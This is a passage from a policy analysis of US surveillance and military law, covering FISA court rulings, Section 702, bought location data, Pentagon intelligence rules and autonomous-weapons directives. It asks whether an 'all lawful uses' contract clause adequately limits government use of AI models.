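Judge Gerard Lynch, writing for the court, called the government's concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". Even the broadest subpoenas the government cited were limited to some person, business or period under investigation, whereas these orders had no such limit and would continue indefinitely. Lynch also relied on the words that follow "relevant", which require an "authorized investigation" and rule out a "threat assessment", the FBI's most preliminary kind of inquiry. Requiring something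 more specific than a threat assessment would have been pointless if records could be relevant to counterterrorism in general.

He rejected the argument that Congress had accepted the interpretation. Congress can adopt a well-known reading of a statute by re-enacting the same words, but the public could not have known about this one, and many members had not seen it. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not share the government's classified description with the rest of the House.

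The ruling came nine years after Howard's order, and it did not stop the programme. Section 215 was about to expire, so the court left the next step to Congress. On 2 June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which prohibited bulk collection under Section 215 after a 180-day transition. The government asked the FISA court to let the collection continue during the transition, and Judge Michael Mosman agreed. He wrote that he disagreed with the Second Circuit's analysis and that its rulings did not bind the FISA court. The NSA stopped the bulk collection on 29 November 2015.

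The bulk collection of telephone records is an example of case C, in which a secret court approves a broad reading. Suppose a supplier had sold the NSA software for searching call records in 2010, under a clause that permitted only lawful uses. Under the court reading, the supplier would have had a good claim, at least in New York. But it would not have known of the claim until the leak in 2013, and the NSA could have answered with dozens of orders signed by federal judges.

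The USA FREEDOM Act replaced bulk collection with a system in which the companies kept the records and the NSA requested those within two hops of an approved number. In 2018 the NSA deleted every record it had received under this system because companies had sent some that it had no right to have, and it shut the system down the next year. *History Shows Congress Can Sunset Section 702*, from the government watchdog group POGO, points out that "the sky didn't fall" when Section 215's main provisions expired in 2020, although the NSA had already ended the telephone programme by then.

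### When the court has ruled against the government

The FISA court has been much tougher on the government for breaking the court's rules than for stretching the meaning of a statute. In January 2009, the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been automatically checking new call records against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the suspicion requirement. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively", and for several months he made the NSA ask the court's permission for each number it used to search the records. He did not question the legality of the collection itself.

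Judge John Bates went further in October 2011, holding that the NSA's rules for handling some communications collected under Section 702 of FISA violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual order for each target. The NSA collected some of these from the cables that carry internet traffic, where its equipment sometimes picked up a bundle of messages because one of them mentioned a target. It had not told the court about the bundles until that May. Bates estimated that the NSA was acquiring as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year. He also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major programme. The NSA tightened its rules, and Bates approved them in November.

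The ruling shows that a secret court can tell an intelligence agency it is breaking the Constitution and get it to change, but the public heard almost nothing about the ruling at the time. In July 2012 Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, got permission to disclose that the court had found some collection unreasonable "on at least one occasion", according to Mother Jones' *Justice Department Fights Release of Secret Court Opinion Finding Unconstitutional Surveillance* (2013). The government released the opinion in August 2013, after a lawsuit and the Snowden leaks.

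With the 2015 act, Congress tried to fix both the one-sided hearings and the secrecy. The court now keeps a panel of outside lawyers with security clearances, and a judge who faces a new or significant legal question must appoint one of them or explain why not. The act also requires the director of national intelligence to review every significant opinion and publish as much of it as possible. Congress added a 180-day deadline for these reviews in 2024.

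The outside lawyers have made some difference. In 2018 they helped persuade Judge James Boasberg that the FBI's procedures for searching Section 702 data were inadequate, partly because the FBI did not record which searches concerned Americans. The Court of Review upheld that part of the ruling in 2019, and the government then changed its procedures. *Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019) describes the two opinions, which the government declassified in October 2019. But an outside lawyer cannot appeal, and can argue only about what the government has told the court.

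Violations continued after the reforms. The ACLU's *Government Releases New Court Opinions Highlighting Further Abuse* describes two opinions that covered numerous breaches by the FBI, NSA and CIA, including a search for information about a sitting state judge. The court can be strict about problems it knows of, but it usually learns of them from the agency that caused them. Walton told The Washington Post in 2013 that the court could not investigate violations itself and had to rely on what the government reported.

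### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 replaced the parts of the post-2001 programme that intercepted the content of communications. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it. If the FISA court approves the rules, the government can order companies to hand over targets' communications for up to a year, and no judge reviews the individual targets. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

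Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government target only foreigners abroad, but some of them write to Americans, so the government collects Americans' messages too. Agencies can search these messages for a particular American without a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains that a federal trial court in New York held in that case that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for such searches. The FISA court has kept approving procedures that don't require one. As with telephone records, an open court and the FISA court have disagreed, and the agencies follow the FISA court.

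Congress last renewed Section 702 for a substantial period in April 2024, when it also widened the range of companies that must assist. Before that, one company, reportedly a data centre operator, had refused an order and argued its case before the FISA court. The court ruled in 2022 that the company did not meet the definition of an "electronic communication service provider", and the Court of Review agreed. Congress then extended the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants.

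Read literally, the new definition could cover a building's landlord or a firm that repairs its routers. The Justice Department promised to apply the definition only to the type of company in the 2022 case, but did not publicly identify that type, and a later attorney general could drop the promise. An AI company that hosts its customers' conversations would probably qualify without stretching the definition. An order could then require the company to hand over data while it also supplies the model used to search that data.

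After short extensions, Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. Collection under it continues because existing orders remain valid until they expire, and the FISA court had approved another year of collection on 17 March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service says that companies still have legal protection if they comply and that the FISA court can hold them in contempt if they don't.

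Once the orders expire, the government will generally need a separate order for each target. Six days before the lapse, the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap. If such an order covered surveillance that FISA regulates, it would revive the argument from 2001 about whether a president can authorise what the statute does not.

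Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress arrives, Sledge reports, while Wyden and others insist on major reforms, including a warrant requirement. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill.

### The withheld ruling of March 2026

In the March order that allows the collection to continue, the judge also rebuked the government, which has not published the order. The New York Times first reported this in April. In Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), a person familiar with the ruling confirmed that the judge had objected to filtering tools that the FBI, NSA and other agencies use on the collected data.

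The objection is about what counts as a "query", the statute's word for a search. Suppose an FBI analyst looks up the messages of a suspected hacker in Minsk, and the results include emails to an accountant in Ohio. If the analyst had typed in the accountant's name, the FBI would have had to record a reason, get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and count the search in its statistics. Instead, the analyst picks the accountant from a menu, and the tool hides all the other results. The agencies had evidently treated this as sorting results they already had. According to the Times, the judge held that it was a search for an American and told the agencies to redesign the tools.

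The issue had arisen earlier, in August 2024, when the Justice Department learned that the FBI was running such a tool. The department later concluded that using it amounted to making new queries. The FBI switched it off in early 2025. The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by critics of the programme, says that the bureau then used a similar tool, apparently with the department's approval. If so, government lawyers again gave a statutory word a narrow meaning in private. The briefing relies on the Times and The Washington Post for its account of the 2026 ruling, so it does not independently confirm their reporting. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) gives a similar description.

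Officials who have commented on the ruling describe it more mildly than Wyden does. Unclassified talking points obtained by Nextgov/FCW state that the court found the proposed approach "could present deficiencies" and that the administration was working to understand the effect on its operations. Wyden, who sits on the committee that oversees the agencies, says the court found "serious violations of Americans' constitutional rights" (The Intercept, 2026). "Could present" suggests a flaw in a plan, while Wyden describes violations that had already happened. Without the text, nobody outside the government can tell which account is closer to what the judge wrote.

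The Justice Department decided to appeal, according to one unnamed source in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026). Supporters of Section 702 defend the FBI's overall record. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* cites a Justice Department calculation that 98.6% of the searches it reviewed followed the rules. The FBI's figures show that its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Both numbers are encouraging, but they depend on the disputed definition of a query. The count and the audit would omit any search that the FBI did not regard as a query.

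The definition of a query would matter much more if analysts used a language model. An analyst could ask it to summarise a target's correspondence and describe everyone in it, and receive a profile of the target's American accountant without having typed or selected any American's name. Whether that request counts as a query, and so needs approval, may depend on a ruling that the model's supplier cannot read. A ban on "mass domestic surveillance" might not prevent this, because, as Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out, the government does not count programmes aimed at foreigners as mass domestic surveillance.

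In April, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to release the opinion within 15 days, but it did not. The statutory deadline passed on 13 September. On 26 October, Wyden and another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, accused the administration of breaking the law (Starks, 2026, *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law*). Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, had earlier promised lawmakers that the government would meet the deadline. His department and the intelligence director's office did not immediately respond to Starks. On 24 November, the privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act.

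Wyden has also warned of a secret legal interpretation related to Section 702. Sources told Mother Jones that he was referring to a different classified opinion, and that some reporters had confused the two. He gave a similar warning in 2011, when he told the Senate that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act. They found out two years later, when The Guardian published the Verizon order.

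## What current law and policy leave open to an AI user

An all-lawful-uses clause permits much of what Anthropic wanted to rule out, even if government lawyers read the law fairly and there are no secret rulings. An agency can already buy detailed records about millions of Americans and have a model analyse them, and the Pentagon itself writes most of the rules that deal specifically with autonomous weapons.

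### Location records and the Fourth Amendment

The Supreme Court has held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect some information that people give to businesses. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court let investigators obtain a suspect's bank records without a warrant, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it did the same for the telephone numbers a suspect had dialled. The Court reasoned that customers take the risk that the business will pass the information on. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine.

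The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). While investigating robberies, the FBI had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that the FBI had needed a warrant. He reasoned that people don't really choose to share this information, since they can hardly live a modern life without a phone, and that the records let police retrace anyone's movements. But he called the decision narrow. It covered seven days or more of records, and he said the Court was not considering collection techniques that involve national security.

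In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court extended the protection to shorter periods. Police in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google identify phones near a credit union around the time of a robbery. Google logged a phone's position roughly 720 times a day and could place it within about 20 metres. Justice Elena Kagan held that obtaining even a short stretch of these records was a search, and she rejected the government's argument based on the third-party doctrine. She left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Lawfare points out that a search only has to be reasonable, so the ruling's practical effect is still uncertain.

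Both cases concerned records that investigators had forced a company to hand over. The opinion in *Chatrie* partly supports each side on whether the government may buy such records instead. Kagan wrote that police intrude on a phone owner's privacy when they "demand the information", which helps an agency that buys it. But she also wrote that the search took place when police "gained access" to the records, and that people reasonably expect records of their phone's location to stay private. There seems to be little reason for that expectation to disappear when the government pays for the records.

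### Buying the same records

Government agencies argue that *Carpenter* applies only to records the government compels someone to hand over, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, listed several other government arguments in a brief supporting Anthropic, filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, has suggested that a data seller may be able to consent to the sale without asking the people in the records, and that intelligence work may be a "special need" that falls outside *Carpenter*.

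Some precedent supports the agencies. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought magazines in a shop had not conducted a search, because he had taken only what the shop offered to any customer. But the magazines belonged to the shop, whereas a location history describes the movements of someone who takes no part in the sale and has probably never heard of the seller.

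Statutes leave the same gap. The Stored Communications Act (1986) generally stops phone and email companies from giving customers' records to the government without a warrant, court order or subpoena, but it does not cover data brokers. The maker of a weather app can therefore sell its users' location data to a broker, who can sell it to the Pentagon. According to the ACLU and CDT, the Pentagon also maintains that FISA does not cover such purchases. Members of Congress have introduced bills to require a warrant for them, but none has become law.

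The military has bought this kind of data for years. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the American data in a separate database, which staff could search only with internal approval. US Special Operations Command bought a product called Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it and trace where else one of them has been. Five parts of the department, including the NSA and the DIA, have bought access to "netflow" records of internet traffic, which can reveal the websites a person visits.

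The department has used some of this data sparingly. The DIA said it had approved searches of its American location data only five times in those two and a half years, and the NSA's director told Senator Wyden in December 2023 that his agency did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States. But the agencies chose these limits themselves, and on their reading of the law they could search the data far more often.

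Purchased data was also central to the dispute with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael gave his account of the break on the *All-In* podcast on 6 March. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had not wanted the Pentagon to use its AI to "bulk collect public information on people". The Spokesman-Review relays a New York Times report that Anthropic had balked at the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial bulk data on Americans but accepted work on material that the government collects under FISA.

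Michael's remark and the Times report describe much the same disagreement, but "public information" sounds much more harmless than "commercial bulk data on Americans". *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that Michael has denied that the Pentagon wants to conduct domestic surveillance, saying that it is not the FBI. The department wrote the definitions that determine whether buying the data counts as surveillance.

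### The Pentagon's vocabulary

Defense Department Manual 5240.01 sets the rules under which the department's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, handle information about Americans. Executive Order 12333 requires such rules, as the Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2016) explains. Several of the manual's terms differ from ordinary usage:

| Term | Ordinary meaning | Meaning in the manual |
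|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gathering information | Receiving information by any means, whether or not the agency keeps it. Viewing a web page without copying or using its contents does not count. |
| Intentionally | On purpose, or knowing what will result | Deliberately seeking information about Americans. Anything else the agency picks up is "incidental", even if it expected to receive it. |
| Publicly available | Open for anyone to see | Also covers anything that the public can get by subscription or purchase. |
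| Domestic surveillance | Watching people inside the country | No definition. "Electronic surveillance" means acquiring private communications, and "physical surveillance" means continuously observing a person's movements as they happen. |

Critics often say that the government does not count data as "collected" until an analyst searches it. Astral Codex Ten uses this claim to explain how a director of national intelligence could deny under oath in 2013 that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The claim has a basis in the department's 1982 regulation, then in force, which counted electronic data as collected only once an agency had processed it into intelligible form. A DIA handbook on the regulation, described by The Intercept (2014), told analysts that they would have to adjust their vocabulary.

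The claim is wrong about the current manual. The department changed the definition in August 2016. Under the new definition, according to an official announcement carried by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, an agency collects information when it receives it. The older usage may survive in the NSA's interception work, which has its own annex. A 2011 NSA directive, declassified in 2013, defined collection as the intentional selection of particular communications.

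The words "intentionally" and "publicly available" in the current manual give agencies more latitude. Suppose the DIA buys a worldwide set of phone records to learn about people in Yemen, and 10 million of the phones belong to Americans. The agency knew the set would include Americans, but it can call their records incidental because it was looking for someone else. The ACLU and CDT argue that agencies use this reasoning to keep and search Americans' data that they expected to receive. The same reasoning covers communications that the NSA intercepts overseas without court approval under Executive Order 12333. Many Americans' emails and location records travel through foreign cables and data centres.

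An agency may also collect Americans' information intentionally if the information fits a listed category, such as "publicly available", and the agency reasonably believes it needs the information for an authorised mission. The manual directs agencies to prefer public sources because they are less intrusive than the alternatives. Under that ranking, buying a year's records of someone's movements is less intrusive than following them for an afternoon. A lawyer could object that a database sold only to governments is not publicly available, but the department's own lawyers would rule on that objection first.

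The manual asks officials to consider whether the volume and sensitivity of Americans' data call for extra safeguards. An agency head or delegate can then approve the collection and decide which safeguards to add.

### Profiling 10 million people

To see how much difference a language model makes, suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys records on 10 million Americans and wants a short profile of each, covering home, workplace, regular companions and unusual trips. The figures below, including both prices, are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, about three-quarters of an English word.

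| | Human analysts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Work per person | 10 minutes | 2,000 tokens |
| Work for 10 million people | About 1.7 million hours | 20 billion tokens |
| Assumed price | $60 an hour | $1 per million tokens |
| Total, excluding the data | About $100 million | $20,000 |

Doing this work by hand would occupy more than 800 analysts for a year, and no agency is likely to put that much effort into people it doesn't suspect. Using a model would cost only $500,000 even at $25 per million tokens, and a small office's budget could cover that.

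The assumption of 2,000 tokens understates the cost of having a model read raw location data, which is much bulkier. A phone logged 720 times a day, like those in *Chatrie*, produces about 263,000 location points a year. At 20 tokens a point, reading them all would take 5.3 million tokens per person and cost roughly $53 million for the whole group. An agency would avoid most of that cost by first using ordinary software to reduce the points to a list of regular stops.

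Accuracy is a more serious problem. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, they would misdescribe 500,000 people, and the analysts might not be able to tell which ones. But an agency might accept the errors if it wanted only a list of leads.

The exercise might most obviously violate the Fourth Amendment, and the argument that it does is stronger after *Chatrie*. The agency would answer that it did not compel anyone to hand over the records. Courts have also usually focused more on how the government obtained information than on how it later used that information. On the department's reading, FISA and the Stored Communications Act would not apply, because the agency bought the records from a broker and did not intercept anything.

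The Privacy Act of 1974 is a more promising constraint. It forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as their religion and political activity, unless a statute expressly authorises the record, the person authorises it, or it falls within an authorised law enforcement activity. Intelligence agencies can exempt themselves from many of the Act's requirements but not from this one. A profile recording that someone prays at a particular mosque or attended a protest would probably violate it, while one recording a commute from Dayton to Columbus would not. But a person could sue over a violation only after learning that the profile existed.

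The manual also bars agencies from collecting information about Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. An agency that can point to a foreign connection has a second purpose, so this ban would not apply. Just Security argues that the Trump administration has made such connections easier to find by designating foreign political groups as terrorist organisations, which could justify looking into Americans linked to them.

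The profiles could include people's political views even if the purchased data did not. Researchers have shown that language models can infer a writer's political views from text that does not state them. An analyst could therefore ask a model who in the dataset was likely to join a protest against immigration raids.

The intelligence agencies' 2024 framework for commercially available data calls for more care with sensitive datasets, but lets each agency decide which ones are sensitive. An agency must consider, for example, whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information. A dataset identifying ten million Americans should easily meet that test, but the agency would then choose the safeguards itself.

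If the agency wanted the profiles for counterintelligence and kept politics and religion out of them, it would probably break no rule that a court has so far enforced against bought data. But existing law already forbids it from compiling a list of the government's critics. The model's supplier could not tell which of the two it was helping with, because both would involve the same records and much the same instructions.

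The Army's record is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. During the Vietnam War it used about 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Some of them sued, but in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not show a specific injury, so it did not rule on whether the surveillance was legal.

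### Rules on autonomous weapons

The main rule specific to autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department sorts weapons into three groups, as Just Security describes:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised weapon chooses its own targets, but an operator watches and can stop it.
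- A fully autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without further action by an operator.

All three are permissible. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes a Pentagon official as saying, at the time of the last revision, that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, criticised the revision for leaving the phrase about human judgment as ambiguous as it was in 2012. Human Rights Watch and the official largely agree about what the directive allows, though they disagree about whether it is good policy.

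The directive's main control is a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most fully autonomous weapons before the department formally develops them, and three officials must also approve before it fields them. They check that the design permits appropriate human judgment, that tests have shown the weapon to work in realistic conditions and that lawyers have reviewed it. Michael, who led the argument against Anthropic's restrictions, is the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the officials who approve development. He would therefore help decide whether the department could develop a weapon built with another company's model.

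The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Some systems do not need the senior review, including supervised weapons that defend a ship or a base against attacks too fast for people to handle. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so an AI agent that chose and attacked computer networks by itself would need no approval under it.

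Suppose the Pentagon wants a language model to direct a group of drones and choose which vehicles they attack in a 10-kilometre square. Officials could decide that a commander who sets the area and the time limit has exercised an appropriate level of judgment, and approve the system after a full review. If the review was taking too long, they could ask for the waiver. If the directive still blocked the system, the secretary or the deputy secretary could amend it. An all-lawful-uses clause would cover the drones in each case, if the attacks were legal.

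The department is likely to amend the directive anyway. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security (NSPM-11) that orders an update. Crowell & Moring (2026) thought this could signal a major change of policy on autonomous warfare. The same memorandum replaced President Biden's 2024 rules on AI in national security without a vote in Congress, so a company that had relied on those rules lost them.

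Congress may write part of the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill passed in that form, the department could no longer delete the requirement. But it would still be the first to decide what "appropriate" means, and courts rarely review how the military designs its weapons.

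### An order the president can waive in private

The president has even more freedom with Executive Order 12333, which a president can change alone. President Reagan issued the order in 1981, and it remains the main source of rules for intelligence work that FISA does not regulate. It limits the purposes for which agencies may collect information about Americans, requires them to use the least intrusive feasible techniques, and prohibits assassination. The former CIA lawyer's example of drones ordered to attack a foreign leader would conflict with the assassination ban.

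Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, made Yoo's 2001 position on executive orders public on 7 December 2007. Whitehouse had read secret OLC opinions and got the government to declassify three propositions from his notes. The first, according to the Congressional Record (2007), was that "an Executive order cannot limit a President" and that a President does not have to issue a new order before departing from an old one.

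Whitehouse said that a law Congress had hurriedly passed that August gave Americans no statutory protection from wiretaps while they were abroad. Only Executive Order 12333 protected them, by limiting such surveillance to people the attorney general had found to be agents of a foreign power. If the president could waive the order without telling anyone, Whitehouse said, no law prevented him from wiretapping an American soldier overseas or a family on holiday in the Caribbean.

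Some of the administration's critics thought the OLC was right about the president's power. A commenter quoted in emptywheel's *When All Executive Orders Turn to Pixie Dust* accepted that a president may decline to follow an executive order unless a statute requires compliance, but objected to the apparent decision to ignore a published order in secret. On this view, an executive order is an instruction from the president to subordinates, and the president can make exceptions to it.

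The best counterargument comes from *United States v. Nixon* (1974), in which the Supreme Court held that a regulation issued by the attorney general bound the executive branch for as long as it remained in force. If the same is true of a published executive order, the president must formally amend it before departing from it. But the case didn't involve an executive order, and Executive Order 12333 states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Someone the agencies had watched in violation of the order would therefore have trouble getting a judge to consider the argument.

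The other two propositions were that the president can determine whether an action is within his own constitutional powers, and that his legal determinations bind the Justice Department. Whitehouse took the first as a denial that courts have the last word. A reply on the legal blog Balkinization (2007) said this would be serious if the president meant to act on his own view even when the courts disagreed. It cited a 1996 OLC opinion that the executive branch must follow settled judicial doctrine. There is often no settled doctrine on surveillance, because nobody has been able to bring a case.

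Congress closed the gap for Americans abroad in July 2008 by requiring the government to get a FISA court order before targeting them. A broader bill by Whitehouse and Senator Russ Feingold, described by emptywheel, would have required public notice whenever a president waived or modified a published order, but Congress did not pass it.

### Limits the department cannot waive

The department's defenders can fairly reply that much of the law is outside its control. No directive can authorise it to wiretap Americans' calls without the orders that FISA requires, and the Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps the military from enforcing civilian law. Congress can also turn a waivable rule into a binding one when it knows of a problem, as it did with the 2008 amendment on Americans abroad.

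The law of war also binds the armed forces, whatever Directive 3000.09 provides. Commanders may not direct attacks at civilians or carry out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Federal law makes serious violations a crime. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the directive also requires people who use autonomous weapons to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. A drone system that could not tell a bus from an armoured vehicle would fail these requirements in most places, even if a commander urgently wanted to use it.

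This reply is stronger for weapons than for purchased data, which few comparable statutes cover. But the law of war judges an attack by its target and its effects. It contains no general rule that a person must choose the target, and the department's law of war manual states that the law does not specifically prohibit autonomy in weapons. A sufficiently accurate machine could meet every requirement and still do what Anthropic's second exception ruled out. The lawyers who conduct the weapons review also work for the department.

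## Arguments on whether legality is a sufficient limit

Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the government promises to obey the law, and its own lawyers usually decide what the law requires. Critics argue that an AI supplier needs something firmer. Their argument has four premises:

1. A limit restrains a party only if someone else can find a breach and make the finding stick.
2. Under a bare all-lawful-uses clause, the customer's lawyers decide first what is lawful, and often last.
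3. Outside checks on those lawyers work too slowly or too weakly in secret matters.
4. Some uses of AI do their harm before any correction comes.

If all four hold, legality is an inadequate limit on uses that are secret, legally doubtful and quick to do harm. It could still be adequate for the Pentagon's other uses of AI, which are probably the majority.

Tillipman comes closest to making the whole argument, writing that the government acts on its own reading of the law and that the supplier's remedies "generally arrive too late to matter". The former CIA lawyer who found little settled law on national security supports the third premise. Among defenders of the clause, Hegseth disputes the second premise with his complaint about private vetoes, and Goldsmith disputes the third with his account of the presidency after 2001.

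### Lawyers who refuse without outside help

The first premise is false if read literally, because officials often obey rules that nobody could enforce against them. Government lawyers have also refused presidents when no court was involved, as the OLC did over Reagan's line-item veto and Comey did over part of Stellar Wind in 2004.

But the 2004 episode also shows why a refusal sometimes works. Bush overrode Comey at first and then backed down, apparently because senior officials were ready to resign. In 2011, Obama found other lawyers who agreed with him about Libya, and nobody resigned. So a weaker version of the premise still holds, which is that a limit is unreliable unless someone outside the chain of command can enforce it. Whether the limit depends on who holds the job matters a good deal to a supplier, because its contract may last through several changes of personnel.

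AI could also reduce the number of people in a position to refuse. Surveillance of a whole population used to need hundreds of analysts, any of whom might object or talk to a reporter, but an agency that gives the work to a model may need only a few supervisors. Anthropic addressed this concern in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the values it wants its model Claude to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) quotes a passage from it comparing Claude with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The paper also notes that Anthropic told Time magazine it would not necessarily train its military models on the same document. The department wants models that do not refuse any lawful request.

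### Whether a company would judge better

The obvious objection to the second premise is that a company has no more right to interpret the law than the government does. Hegseth made this point in a post on 27 February 2026, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Mowshowitz reproduces the post in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*. Government lawyers know the facts of an operation, which a company's lawyers mostly don't, and they answer to officials whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms rather than to shareholders.

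This is a good reason not to let the supplier decide, but the second premise doesn't require the supplier to decide. It claims only that the customer decides, and the customer is no more neutral than the supplier. James Madison wrote in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787) that nobody may be a judge in his own cause, because his interest would bias his judgment. His reasoning rules out both parties and supports leaving the decision to a third, as ordinary contracts do with the courts. The disagreement therefore depends on the third premise, since the government's lawyers can safely decide first if someone else can reliably correct them.

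### Why a court may never rule

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. This is hard to show when surveillance is secret. On the day in 2008 when Congress created Section 702 of FISA, a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued to stop it. They regularly spoke to foreigners who were likely to interest the NSA, and some had begun travelling abroad to talk to them in person.

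The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending" and that theirs depended on five guesses:

- the government would target their foreign contacts
- it would use Section 702 and not some other power
- the FISA court would approve
- the interception would succeed
- the plaintiffs would be on the other end of the intercepted call or email

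If each guess had an 80% chance of being right, all five would be right for a single contact 33% of the time. For a lawyer with ten such contacts, the chance that the NSA intercepted at least one of them would be 98%, if the chances were independent. Justice Stephen Breyer did not make this calculation, but he argued in dissent that the interceptions were very likely and that courts often act on likelihoods.

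Alito answered the worry that nobody could sue by noting that the government must notify criminal defendants before using such evidence against them. The Justice Department had assured the Court of this, but prosecutors were not notifying defendants whose cases had begun with Section 702 surveillance. The department changed its practice later in 2013 and notified several defendants, including Agron Hasbajrami, whose case produced the ruling that agencies need a warrant to search the data for an American's communications. That ruling came 13 years after his arrest, and the judge still let prosecutors keep the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

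Standing is less of an obstacle when the government kills someone. The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights have sued on behalf of two families in Trinidad and Tobago who lost relatives in a boat strike. Their injury is not speculative, so their suit could lead to a ruling on whether the strikes are legal.

The government can try to stop such a case with the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the crash of a B-29 bomber that killed three civilian engineers. Their widows asked for the accident report, the Air Force claimed it contained secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted the claim without reading the report. The report, which became public about half a century later, described poor maintenance, and the families said it contained no secrets.

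Sometimes the state secrets privilege ends a case. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, produced enough evidence to show it had standing to challenge the NSA's monitoring of internet cables, but an appeals court dismissed its suit in 2021 because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

The state secrets privilege can defeat a contractor too. In 1991 the Navy cancelled its contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft and blamed the two manufacturers for delays. They replied that the government had withheld knowledge about stealth technology that they needed. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held unanimously that trying this defence would expose secrets, so it left both sides where they stood when the dispute reached court. An AI supplier complaining about a classified use could get the same result, which would favour the department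 because it would already have obtained and used the model.

### Briefings, inspectors and the oversight board

Congress can cut off money, demand documents and change the law, but the White House may brief as few as eight members on the most sensitive matters. This group, the Gang of Eight, consists of the party leaders in each house and the senior members of the intelligence committees. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the leading Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended such a briefing on Stellar Wind in July 2003. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney that day, he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not assess the programme without consulting staff, which the rules forbade. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the programme continued unchanged.

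Inspectors general investigate their own departments, and much of what the public knows about Stellar Wind comes from them. But the NSA's inspector general learned of the programme only in the summer of 2002, about ten months after it began, and the fullest report came out after the programme had ended. The secretary of defense can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating intelligence or operational matters, though Congress must then be told.

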